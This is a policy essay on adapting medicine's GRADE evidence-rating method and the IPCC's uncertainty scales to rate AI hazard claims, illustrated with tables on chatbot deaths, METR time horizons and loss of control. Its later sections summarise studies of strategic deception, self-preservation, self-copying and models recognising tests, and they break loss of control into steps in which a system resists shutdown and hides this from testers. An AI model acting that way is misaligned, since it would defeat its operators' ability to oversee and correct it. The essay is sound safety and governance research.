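An invented example shows what a government would lose by ranking hazards by certainty. In one country, a medical chatbot gives faulty advice that kills people every year, and good records show how many. The government also fears an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people.

| | Faulty chatbot | AI-assisted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 20 a year | 1 million |
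| Chance in a given year | It happens every year | Best guess 1 in 10,000, but anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths per year | 20 (15 to 25) | 100 (1 to 10,000) |
| Certainty | High | Very low |

A ministry that prioritized high-certainty hazards would deal with the chatbot first, although the best guess for deaths from the attack is five times as high. Accounting for the uncertainty widens the gap. If the ministry gave equal weight to 1, 100 and 10,000 expected deaths from the attack, the average would be about 3,370.

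Nearly all of the 3,370 comes from the highest guess. Without that guess, the average drops to about 50, and anyone can raise the average by imagining something worse. These are serious objections to using the average, but they don't support ranking by certainty.

It's more useful to ask how likely the attack would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the ministry can afford only one safeguard. One would prevent all the chatbot deaths, and the other would halve the chance of an attack. The second saves more lives if the attack's expected toll is above 40 a year, which means a chance above 1 in 25,000. The best guess is 2.5 times that chance, and the lowest guess is one-fortieth of it. The ministry can't be confident which safeguard would save more lives, so it has to consider which mistake would be worse. Research on the attack would be more useful than research on chatbot deaths, because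 better data on the attack could change the ministry's choice, whereas the chatbot figure is already good enough.

### The evidence dilemma

Ministries seldom have time to wait for that research. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the evidence dilemma as a problem of timing, because evidence lags behind AI development. Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

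Governments have reason to fear acting too early as well as too late, although the UN Panel's wording makes delay look like the only danger. The Panel's members report that dozens of governance instruments are already in use and that people rarely measure whether they work.

GRADE would worsen the dilemma if governments required a rating of moderate or high certainty before acting. Direct evidence of harm from a future system comes only after somebody has built it, and direct evidence of a catastrophe perhaps only after it has happened. The requirement would therefore rule out prevention for most of the hazards in the table above.

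### The case that high bars delay action

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make the fullest argument against such a rule. While not opposed to using evidence, they argue that the evidence available at any moment is a biased sample of the risks, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies publish what suits them. When users reported in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat had threatened them, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on how they arose. Lawyers advise companies against recording dangers in writing, since the documents may be disclosed in court.

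A company that runs no tests, or keeps the results private, helps keep the GRADE rating of the evidence on its product's hazards at very low. If regulators had to wait for a higher rating before acting, this would protect the company from regulation.

Casper and colleagues also note that in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted doubt and called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

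These cases support the argument to different degrees. Tobacco is a poor parallel for future AI, because by 1965 large studies had found that smokers died of lung cancer at roughly ten times the rate of non-smokers. Under GRADE, an effect that large can raise observational evidence from low to high certainty, so an honest panel would have weakened the industry's position. The ozone layer is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. The warnings proved right in all four cases, so a fair test of the argument would also need to include false alarms.

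The example of the space shuttle Challenger doesn't depend on such selection. Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think that record contributed to people neglecting safety warnings. By the arithmetic for tests without failures, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%.

Their remedy depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a system, and process rules, which govern how the developer works. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures, including registering the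 most advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute, while the European Union had nine.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to the list. The first is about paperwork, and they reply that large developers have already voluntarily promised some of the most demanding measures. The second is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. That reply is less convincing for a company whose foreign rivals don't have the same duties.

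*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar position by widening the definition of evidence. It counts observed harms and also predictions that draw on technical methods and historical experience, and it uses the tobacco industry as one of its case studies. GRADE has no starting level for historical comparisons, so a panel that adopted the wider definition would have to judge them without GRADE's help.

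### The case for a high bar

Medicine has shown the danger of acting on weak evidence. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy after menopause protected women against heart disease, and equally weak evidence suggested that it raised the risk of breast cancer. Doctors took guideline panels' recommendations of the treatment as strong, and many urged it on their patients. Randomised trials later showed that it did not protect against heart disease, at least in women well past menopause, and that it did raise the risk of breast cancer. Andrews and colleagues recount this in the 2013 instalment of *GRADE guidelines* and conclude that the evidence justified a weak recommendation at most. Had doctors known of a low rating, they could have told women that the treatment's benefits and harms were uncertain.

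In AI policy, too, an estimate with a number and an expert's name attached can be mistaken for a finding, and a "very low" rating warns readers that it is not one. Raters must also give reasons for the rating, such as an imprecise trial or an outdated model, which funders can use to decide what to study next.

Kapoor and Narayanan are the best-known defenders of a high bar for restrictive AI policy. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, allows some precaution but argues that a measure needs stronger justification for each of three features: restricting activity before anyone has shown harm, burdening companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypassing normal democratic procedure.

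Their main argument is that controlling AI would be hard and could sacrifice large benefits. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Rivals can match the leading models within months, so they expect that controls would gain little time and that governments would have to keep tightening them. They also point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some, arguing that encryption would help criminals. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the government kept the restrictions, it would have given up a large benefit to prevent a harm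 it had only predicted.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen society's defences, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools secure their computers. These measures help even if the AI risk turns out not to be real, so a mistaken forecast does little harm. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also argues that reducing uncertainty should be a major policy goal in its own right.

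This is a good argument about misuse, where defenders have a long record to learn from. But it is incomplete, because the claim that defences will keep up is also a forecast, and a GRADE panel would have little reason to rate it above the forecast of harm. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful and that governments have neglected this kind of defence. The 2026 essay also contains little about loss of control, where defenders have no comparable record.

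The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan describe transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground, and these overlap with the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. They disagree mainly about limits on training or releasing models, though Casper and colleagues, too, would sometimes postpone such limits when too little is known.

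### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE's developers say a low rating need not block action, because a rating does not decide what to do. Guyatt (2011), in *GRADE guidelines 1*, calls the method appropriate and helpful whether the evidence is of high or very low quality. Andrews and colleagues discourage strong recommendations when certainty is low, but describe five situations that can justify one. In each, the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong. The AI column below is an inference.

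| Situation | Medical example | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit when life is in danger | Plasma or vitamin K for a patient on a blood thinner who is bleeding in the brain | An untested fix for an attack under way on hospitals |
| Weak evidence of benefit, strong evidence of harm or high cost | Against head-to-toe scans for cancer | Against a costly ban that may not lower the risk |
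| Options seem equally good on weak evidence, and one is clearly less harmful | Antibiotics instead of radiation or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma | The less intrusive of two similar safeguards |
| Options are equally good on strong evidence, and one may be harmful | Avoiding certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | The model with no signs of deception, if two do the job equally well |
| Strong evidence of modest benefit, weak evidence of possible catastrophe | Against testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against releasing a model that adds little and might enable mass harm |

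Kapoor and Narayanan could cite the scans in this table, and advocates of restriction could cite testosterone. The testosterone case applies only if the benefit is modest. The benefits of AI as a whole may be enormous, as the UN Panel's members write, so the case can't justify stopping AI altogether. But the benefit of releasing a new version a few months early might well be modest if the previous version is nearly as good. The same catastrophe could therefore justify a strong recommendation to delay a release but only a weak one to halt development.

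The closest medical precedent may be the recommendation on oseltamivir for patients in hospital with avian influenza. The evidence was of very low quality, consisting of a few small groups of patients, preclinical studies and good trials in ordinary seasonal flu. The panel still made a strong recommendation to treat, partly because the disease was so severe, and noted that treating occasional cases would not cost much. The same reasoning would support an inexpensive precaution against a severe AI hazard, such as reporting serious incidents to a regulator, but not an expensive one.

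Strong recommendations can also rest on weak evidence in ordinary cases. Alexander and colleagues, in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014), examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. The 43 guidelines that graded both the evidence and the recommendations contained 289 strong recommendations. Of these, 95 rested on low-certainty evidence and 65 on very low-certainty evidence, together more than half.

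They then checked those 160 recommendations against GRADE's guidance. Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, judged the 160 as follows:

| Judgement | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Fitted one of the five situations | 25 |
| The evidence deserved a moderate or high rating | 33 |
| Statements of good practice | 29 |
| Should have been conditional | 73 |

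They warned that such inconsistency might threaten the integrity of the process. The panels behind the 33 recommendations in the second row made a different error: they rated their evidence too harshly.

When researchers asked panel members for their reasons, some doubted that conditional recommendations had any value or feared that people would ignore them. Others mentioned politics, or felt sure of a benefit they had rated as uncertain. *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) attributes part of the problem to a limited understanding of GRADE and recommends more training, but training would not remove the political pressure. Hilton Boon and colleagues describe a continuing tension between presenting evidence in the methodologically correct way and meeting the needs of decision-makers in political settings. They cite the UN, which called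 in 2016 for unconditional cash to be the default form of disaster aid, even though the studies in the relevant review covered only droughts.

A panel on AI would face the same temptation to make its advice sound stronger in order to be heard. The two existing international AI assessments have a different problem, because neither makes policy recommendations. In health, a panel can use its recommendation to tell governments to act despite weak evidence. If either AI assessment adopted GRADE's ratings without recommendations, governments would see "very low" without that advice.

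## What a modified certainty scale would require

Climate scientists have rated claims about the future on shared scales for more than two decades, and engineers have begun to calculate how much confidence an argument for an AI system's safety deserves. A scale for AI hazards could borrow from both, but it could also inherit their problems. It would also need a name other than GRADE. The GRADE Working Group's minimum requirements for saying that a panel used GRADE include explicitly considering every domain, and a panel that replaced some domains would not meet them.

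### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors two scales for expressing uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. The IPCC used the same note for its sixth assessment, according to O'Reilly's *Uncertainty*, a short history of the scales.

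The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors judge the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and confidence increases with both. Theory, models and expert judgement all count as evidence, so authors can rate a statement about the year 2100. But the scale is loose, because Mastrandrea and colleagues let author teams assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement. They also warn against reading confidence as a probability.

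For probabilities, authors use the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors choose a scale according to how much scientists know. If scientists know little about the processes behind a quantity, authors report only their judgements of evidence and agreement, such as "limited evidence, medium agreement", with no confidence level. If scientists know the direction of change or the order of magnitude, authors give a confidence level where possible. They add a likelihood only when they can work out a probability. When one finding depends on another, they rate the cause and the effect separately, so they can report that severe damage would very probably follow from an event they know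 little about.

An AI panel could use both of these rules. Under the first, it would describe the evidence for a claim that nobody can measure instead of rating the claim "very low". The second suits claims of the form "if a system could do this, then that would follow".

The IPCC's treatment of alarming possibilities is less encouraging. Its authors are supposed to reserve low and very low confidence for areas of major concern, but *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) notes that the final reports largely leave out very-low-confidence statements. O'Reilly describes how the fourth assessment excluded rapid ice-sheet flow, though it noted the exclusion. A country would build different levees for the high end of sea-level rise than for the middle, so the 2010 note encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

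### Why the two scales are hard to combine

IPCC reports sometimes use both scales in one sentence, for example by calling the collapse of a major Atlantic current this century very unlikely, with high confidence. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the difference between its scales remains unclear.

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked experts contributing to the reports what range of probabilities they understood by a likelihood term paired with a confidence level. For "likely", 50% of the experts' ranges fell inside the official band when confidence was high and 18% when it was medium. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. Medium confidence made the ranges wider and pulled them towards 50%. Not all of this is error, because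 the IPCC's guidance note does not explain how medium confidence should affect a probability band.

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, proposed a way to connect the probability and confidence scales. Scientists would collect the probability distributions that the evidence allows and rank them by plausibility. The most plausible ones alone give a narrow range of probabilities at medium confidence, and adding less plausible ones widens the range and raises the confidence to high. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objected that climate scientists rarely have such a collection and have no principled way to rank it. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that this objection rests on two misunderstandings.

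An AI panel has even fewer distributions to rank than the IPCC, so it can't follow the full procedure. But it can still use the trade-off between precision and confidence by answering the same question twice, giving a narrow range that it is unsure of and a wide range that it trusts.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how sure a decision-maker can be of such an argument. They compare the problem to weather forecasting. A forecaster whose predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20 can have 95% confidence in the next one. The 95% describes the forecasting process and its record, and is separate from any probability stated in the forecast.

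The idea was tested on part of an argument that an AI system would not enable serious cyberattacks. In that part, the developer claims that it could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It would have to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five, and shut the system down within one more. These three steps and four supporting assumptions make up the argument's seven components.

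Barrett and colleagues assigned invented probabilities of 60% to 90% to seven components. Multiplying them, which assumes that they are independent, gives about 17%. Adding up the doubts (100% minus each probability) gives 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. Either method would require a probability of about 99.3% for each component to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such figures where the evidence concerns uncertain future events.

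They also tried to make the probabilities less subjective with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. They used language models as the experts. Over ten runs, the estimated chance that serious attacks might stay undisclosed was 69%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This shows that the method gives repeatable answers, but those answers could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

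A panel may find the search for doubts the more useful part of the proposal. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to reason towards the conclusion that their own system is safe, so they want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch.

### The closest published scale

Several AI papers borrow from medical evidence grading without rating hazards. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) uses GRADE's levels to sort types of evidence, with expert judgement at the bottom. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sets out a ladder of claims for science done with AI, and describes support for a claim by several qualities instead of a single score.

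Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, come much closer. They rated 19 studies on eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters scored each study on three checks:

- whether it measured the property it claimed to measure
- whether it covered the whole property
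- whether its results would carry over to real use

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". Studies that mostly scored "proceed with caution" made a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on their findings. A single "insufficient" score made a study "speculative".

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, the ability to copy itself speculative, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues stress that plausibility here describes the evidence and is not a probability, but "weakly plausible" still sounds a lot like "not very likely".

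The scale also has a floor like GRADE's. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that a positive finding in an artificial setting can get the same "speculative" label as a study that found nothing. They suspect that researchers could never responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties. If so, the ratings for those properties would stay low however dangerous the systems became.

The rating for situational awareness is already dated. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2025, and by December 2026 UK AISI had reported a model that considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but it matters for safety.

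### A dated claim with a threshold

These precedents and GRADE's difficulties suggest seven requirements for a modified scale. The requirements, and the levels and deductions attached to them, are inferences that no assessment body has adopted.

A rater needs a claim that could turn out to be wrong. GRADE already asks for a threshold, but drug claims rarely need a deadline. A hazard claim should name the kind of system, the outcome, the threshold, the date, and any safeguards. For example, "AI may soon do long projects alone" would become "by the end of 2028, a public model will complete half of the METR software tasks that have checkable answers and take a skilled person 2,000 hours".

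The panel should also state the chance that the predicted outcome won't happen. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving the chance of dying alongside the chance of surviving, because people react differently to the two. Barrett and colleagues prefer to give executives only the chance of the bad outcome, since positive wording can encourage risk-taking. A panel that advises governments with opposing interests would be safer printing both.

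### Likelihood beside certainty

For each claim, the panel would give a probability band and, separately, a level of certainty. Certainty would depend on how far better evidence could reasonably move the probability, with less movement meaning higher certainty. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no study will change that. A candidate in an election between two unknowns may also seem to have a 50% chance of winning, but a single poll could move that estimate a long way.

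The probabilities will often have to be judgements. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that frequencies from repeated trials do not capture uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and that risk scientists often suggest subjective probabilities instead. The panel should print the numbers next to the words, as Kause and colleagues recommend, and put likelihood and certainty in separate sentences so that neither distorts the other.

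Where certainty is low, the panel can widen the range. At the current pace, METR's longest time horizon would reach about 3,300 hours by the end of 2028. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 320 hours. A panel could have low certainty that the horizon will pass 2,000 hours by then and moderate certainty that it will pass 300.

### A starting level based on past predictions

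GRADE starts randomised trials at high certainty because randomisation removes confounding, which is a good reason to trust their estimates of an intervention's effect on the people in the trial. Randomisation does not justify trusting a forecast, a trend or a laboratory scenario about a future system, so the starting level for these should depend on how well the method has predicted similar outcomes before.

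| Starting level | Record of the method on this kind of claim |
|---|---|
| High | It has held up repeatedly, and an error of the usual size would not change the answer |
| Moderate | Somebody has checked it at least once, and an error as large as the worst so far would not change the answer |
| Low | Somebody has checked it, and an error that large would change the answer |
| No level | Nobody has been able to check it |

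Randomised trials still start at high certainty under this rule, at least for effects on people. Their record includes overturning observational findings such as the supposed heart benefits of hormone replacement. A method with no record gets no certainty level, and the panel instead describes the evidence and agreement in words, as the IPCC does.

A weakness of the rule is that a method can build a good record in a calm period and then fail when conditions change, for instance if AI starts to do most AI research. The panel should therefore state the conditions under which the method built its record.

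### The distance between the tested and the claimed system

GRADE lowers certainty by one or two levels for indirectness, which cannot distinguish a small gap between the evidence and the claim from an enormous one. A modified scale would grade the size of that gap and report the grade beside the certainty rating.

| Distance | What researchers tested and what the claim is about | Usual deduction |
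|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same system, with the same kind of users | None |
| 1 | The same system, with other users or in another setting | Up to one level |
| 2 | A later system of the same kind, which evaluators can test now | One level, or two if nobody has run a short comparison test |
| 3 | A future system of the same kind | Three levels, unless the method's record covers the gap |
| 4 | A kind of system with no tested predecessor | No level given |

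The exception at distance 3 avoids counting the same doubt twice. If a trend's starting level is based on how well it predicted later models from earlier ones, that level already accounts for the gap between them.

Printing the grade partly solves the floor problem. A randomised trial of 2025 models and a pundit's guess might both be rated very low for a claim about 2028, but the trial would appear as "very low, distance 3, started at high" and the guess as "no level". Readers could then see that testing newer models would improve the trial's rating, and that no such test is available for the guess.

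### Who controlled the evidence

GRADE reviewers would suspect publication bias in nearly every result from an AI developer, so it would help more to ask about control:

- Who chose the model version and the tests?
- Who could stop publication?
- Has anyone else seen the full logs?

If one interested party controlled all three, the panel would lower a claim's rating by one level when that party would like the claim to be true, so a developer's report that its own model misbehaved would keep its rating.

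The same check applies to people who warn about AI. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and they note that striking positive findings attract more attention than null results. All three raters list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, as an affiliation. The team published every score, so outsiders can redo the ratings, and its verdicts were more cautious than a campaigner would probably choose. Even so, a panel should recruit raters from organisations that disagree.

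### An expiry date and events that trigger a review

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why engineers cannot certify an AI system once and leave its safety argument unchanged. People discover new abilities after a model's release, and a company that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice.

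Assessments become outdated in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, draws on evidence published before December 2025. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about eightfold in the 11 months after that cutoff.

A reassuring claim about what models cannot do should therefore expire after about one doubling period, or roughly four months at the current pace. An alarming claim about an ability can stand for longer, and a claim about how a model behaves should expire when its developer releases a new version. Some events should trigger a review before the expiry date:

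- a new model clearly beats the tested one on a short comparison test
- a supplier updates the model inside a product
- a developer removes or weakens a safeguard
- a serious incident contradicts the rating
- the best models reach the ceiling of the benchmark behind the claim

After the expiry date, the panel should mark the rating "lapsed" instead of lowering it to very low, because the old evidence still describes the old system correctly.

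### Rating a chain of steps

Most catastrophic hazards require several things to happen in turn. Suppose a harm requires four steps, each with a probability of 80%. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they are not, it can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the same circumstances would block all four steps, and 20% if no two steps would fail in the same circumstances, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

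A panel can avoid assuming independence by estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole chain, but the result is only as good as the estimates. If each of four steps is put at 80% but could plausibly be anything from 60% to 95%, the result could be anything from 13% to 81%.

A weakest-link rule gives the chain the lowest rating of any of its steps. The rule is simple and resembles GRADE's practice of limiting the overall rating to the lowest among the critical outcomes. But it does not produce a probability, and a chain of four moderate-certainty steps receives the same rating as a single such step. Uuk and colleagues use a weakest-link rule for the three checks within a study, but decline to combine their eight properties because nobody has validated a model of how the properties interact.

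A modified scale could use both rules. Multiplying the conditional probabilities would give the likelihood, with its range. Certainty would be no higher than that of the weakest step, as Brozek and colleagues advise for models, but counting only the steps that noticeably change the result. The panel would also name the weakest step, because research would help most there.

A chain can be misleading if the rater overlooks other routes to the same harm. If two independent routes each have a 41% chance, the chance that at least one leads to the harm is 65%. A chain can also be misleading if the rater splits a step without changing the numbers. If an 80% step is divided into two equal parts, each should get about 89%, but a rater who gives each part 80% lowers the step to 64%. Barrett and colleagues similarly note that a more thorough safety case can end up with lower confidence because it has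 more components.

Adding steps to an argument can wrongly lower the estimated probability of its conclusion. In a safety case that error is at least cautious, because it lowers confidence that the system is safe, but in a hazard claim it makes the harm look less likely. A long, detailed catastrophe scenario can therefore get a reassuringly low probability, so a second team should estimate the probability of the whole chain directly as a check.

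### GRADE's eight domains

| Domain | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Reworded | Leaked answers, faulty graders, weak elicitation and test recognition replace most of the checks written for patients |
| Inconsistency | Kept | Reviewers can compare intervals and thresholds in the same way, once they have separated different models and tools |
| Imprecision | Kept | The arithmetic is the same for patients and test questions, if reviewers count only independent observations |
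| Indirectness | Replaced | Two levels cannot cover the range of gaps, so a printed distance grade takes over |
| Publication bias | Replaced | Reviewers would suspect it almost everywhere, so they ask who controlled the evidence |
| Large effect | Reworded | What matters for a projection is how far the estimate lies beyond the threshold |
| Dose-response gradient | Reworded | It supports claims within the tested range but not beyond it |
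| Bias against the result | Kept | It works for AI tests, for example when missing tasks hide part of a speedup |

The starting level changes most, though it is not a domain. *Misusing I² for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* recommends that GRADE users make each judgement on a continuum, not as a yes-or-no decision. That applies here too, and two borderline concerns can together justify taking off one level.

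### Three claims on both scales

| | Effect on users | Projected time horizon | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades in the courses studied | By the end of 2028, a public model will have a time horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's checkable software tasks | By the end of 2035, an AI system will keep operating for 30 days while its operators try to stop it |
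| GRADE rating | Moderate | Very low | Very low, or no rating |
| Likelihood | Likely | About as likely as not | Not assigned |
| Modified certainty | Moderate | Low | No level (limited evidence, low agreement) |
| Distance | 0 | 3, mostly covered by the method's record | 4 |
| Review | When the claim is about a newer tutor | At METR's next measurement | When evidence on any step changes |

Both scales rate the evidence on the tutor as moderate, and a modified scale ought to match GRADE where GRADE works. Liu and colleagues ran a randomised trial, so the evidence starts at high. It loses one level for imprecision because the result across all courses was significant only at the 10% level. It loses nothing for control because the tutor's makers are unlikely to have wanted this result. The claim that next year's version of the tutor will also lower grades would be at distance 3, so it would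 lose up to three more levels and end at very low.

The scales differ on the time horizon claim. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes about 6.2 doublings, and 25 months remain, so the claim will be true if the doubling time averages four months or less. METR's current estimate is 3.6 months, and the average since March 2025 is about 4.2, so "about as likely as not" is a fair description of the claim's likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use that phrase to express a lack of knowledge, but here it comes from a calculation.

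Certainty starts at low because the earlier projection was too low by a factor of almost four after 20 months. An error in the opposite direction, growing at the same monthly rate, would leave the horizon at about 650 hours. The deadline is slightly further ahead than the 20 months in the record, so a stricter rater might lower certainty by another level.

The same method supports more confidence about a closer threshold. The claim that horizons will pass 40 hours by the end of 2027 would be rated very likely, with moderate certainty, because an error of that size would still leave a horizon of about 140 hours.

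For loss of control, a panel could divide the claim into four steps, each conditional on the ones before:

| Step | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers deploy systems that can work alone for weeks | Time horizons would reach that length by 2035 even if they doubled only every 20 months or so | Moderate at best |
| A system resists being stopped | Uuk and colleagues rate self-preservation weakly plausible, from two studies of artificial crises | Low at best |
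| It conceals this from testers | Strategic deception has the broadest evidence, in seven assessments, but mostly from prompted scenarios | Low |
| It withstands its operators' efforts | Two studies of self-copying disagree, and nobody has tested a system against determined operators | No level |

The panel cannot multiply these into a probability, because there is no defensible number for the last step. But it can give governments more information than a "very low" rating. It could write that it cannot put a probability on loss of control or rule it out, that laboratory evidence weakly supports two of the steps, and that the least-studied question is whether operators could stop a system that resisted. A government could fund shutdown drills and containment tests on that basis.

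A hurried reader may take a blank likelihood for zero, so a panel that gives no number should also state that it cannot rule the harm out. IPCC authors noted that they had left out rapid ice flow, but this note did not give planners enough to act on.

### Testing the scale

A scale is of little use if two competent teams get different answers from it. Uuk and colleagues published all 75 of their scores, with agreement statistics. Their three raters were unanimous on 60% of the scores. On average, two raters agreed about 73% of the time, but nearly 79% of all ratings were "proceed with caution", so two raters choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 64% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that raters achieve. Here it is (73 − 64) ÷ (100 − 64), or about 0.25, close to the published 0.24.

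Uuk and colleagues argue that kappa understates agreement when one category dominates, and they report an alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, of 0.67. They have a point, since raters split between "reasonable" and "insufficient" on only two of the 75 items. But the low kappa also shows that the raters seldom agreed on which studies were better or worse than the usual "caution". Agreement can be high on a scale that puts nearly everything in one category, even if the scale does little to separate stronger studies from weaker ones.

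To test a modified scale fairly, researchers would give the same 50 or so claims to several teams, have half the teams use GRADE and half the new scale, and compare both the agreement and the spread of ratings. Raters should write down their judgements before discussing them, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident. They should also work without a shared AI-written assessment, which Uuk and colleagues' raters partly had.

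Agreement alone doesn't show that the ratings are right. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) calls for measures of confidence to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often claims come true, in cases where this can be checked. It can be checked for claims that specify a date. If a panel gives 20 claims a probability of 80%, about 16 should come true. If only 10 did, the panel would almost certainly have been overconfident, since a well-calibrated panel would see 10 or fewer come true only about 0.3% of the time.

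The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, can be used to compare raters with other forecasters. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a well-calibrated forecaster who always says 80% averages 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Raters would need to record an exact probability as well as a band such as "likely", which covers both 70% and 95%.

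The certainty levels would need a separate test. If certainty describes how far new evidence could move a probability, probabilities rated high-certainty should change less at the next review than those rated low-certainty. A panel that reviews its claims every four months could check this within about two years. If the high-certainty probabilities changed just as much, the levels would be meaningless and the panel should drop them.

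None of these tests can validate a rating for a catastrophe that has not happened. They provide weaker evidence by showing whether the panel judges the earlier steps well. The panel would also have to choose which claims to score before knowing which ones were easy, or its record would overstate its accuracy.

### Objections

One objection is that the scale would add false precision. The deductions for distance are conventions, and no data show that one kind of gap should lower a rating by two levels and another by three. Small changes in strictness can move many ratings. When Uuk and colleagues imagined a stricter rater, all six "weakly plausible" properties except strategic deception fell to "speculative". Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get credible numbers even for a small part of one argument.

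This is a good reason to publish the range of ratings that a strict and a generous rater would give, as Uuk and colleagues did, but a weaker reason to avoid levels altogether. Assessors who call a risk "plausible" make the same judgement without showing how, and nobody can later check whether they were right. Barrett and colleagues also concluded that estimating confidence improves a safety case even when the resulting number is doubtful.

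Another objection is that careful prose conveys uncertainty better than a scale does. IPCC authors have made this complaint about their own scales. In the survey by Kause and colleagues, one social scientist described struggling to convey findings about human behaviour while being "shoehorned" into the confidence language, and another author said that people use uncertainty statements to dismiss findings entirely. O'Reilly describes how government delegates used the scales as a tactic at the 2021 approval meeting, where Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "dominant" because it was not calibrated language. She also argues that the scales push aside knowledge that is hard to rate on them, such as small-scale anthropological studies.

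The objection is right about claims at distance 4, where the modified scale also uses a description in words. It is less convincing for measured effects and short projections. Bengio and colleagues called three different rates of progress "plausible", and a likelihood band for each would have shown readers which one the experts expected. A panel can keep its prose and add the bands, and it can limit stalling by not letting governments negotiate the ratings line by line. The staff time needed is a harder problem. Reviewing even 30 claims every four months would mean 90 reviews a year, and the UN Panel had only about three months to write its whole preliminary report.
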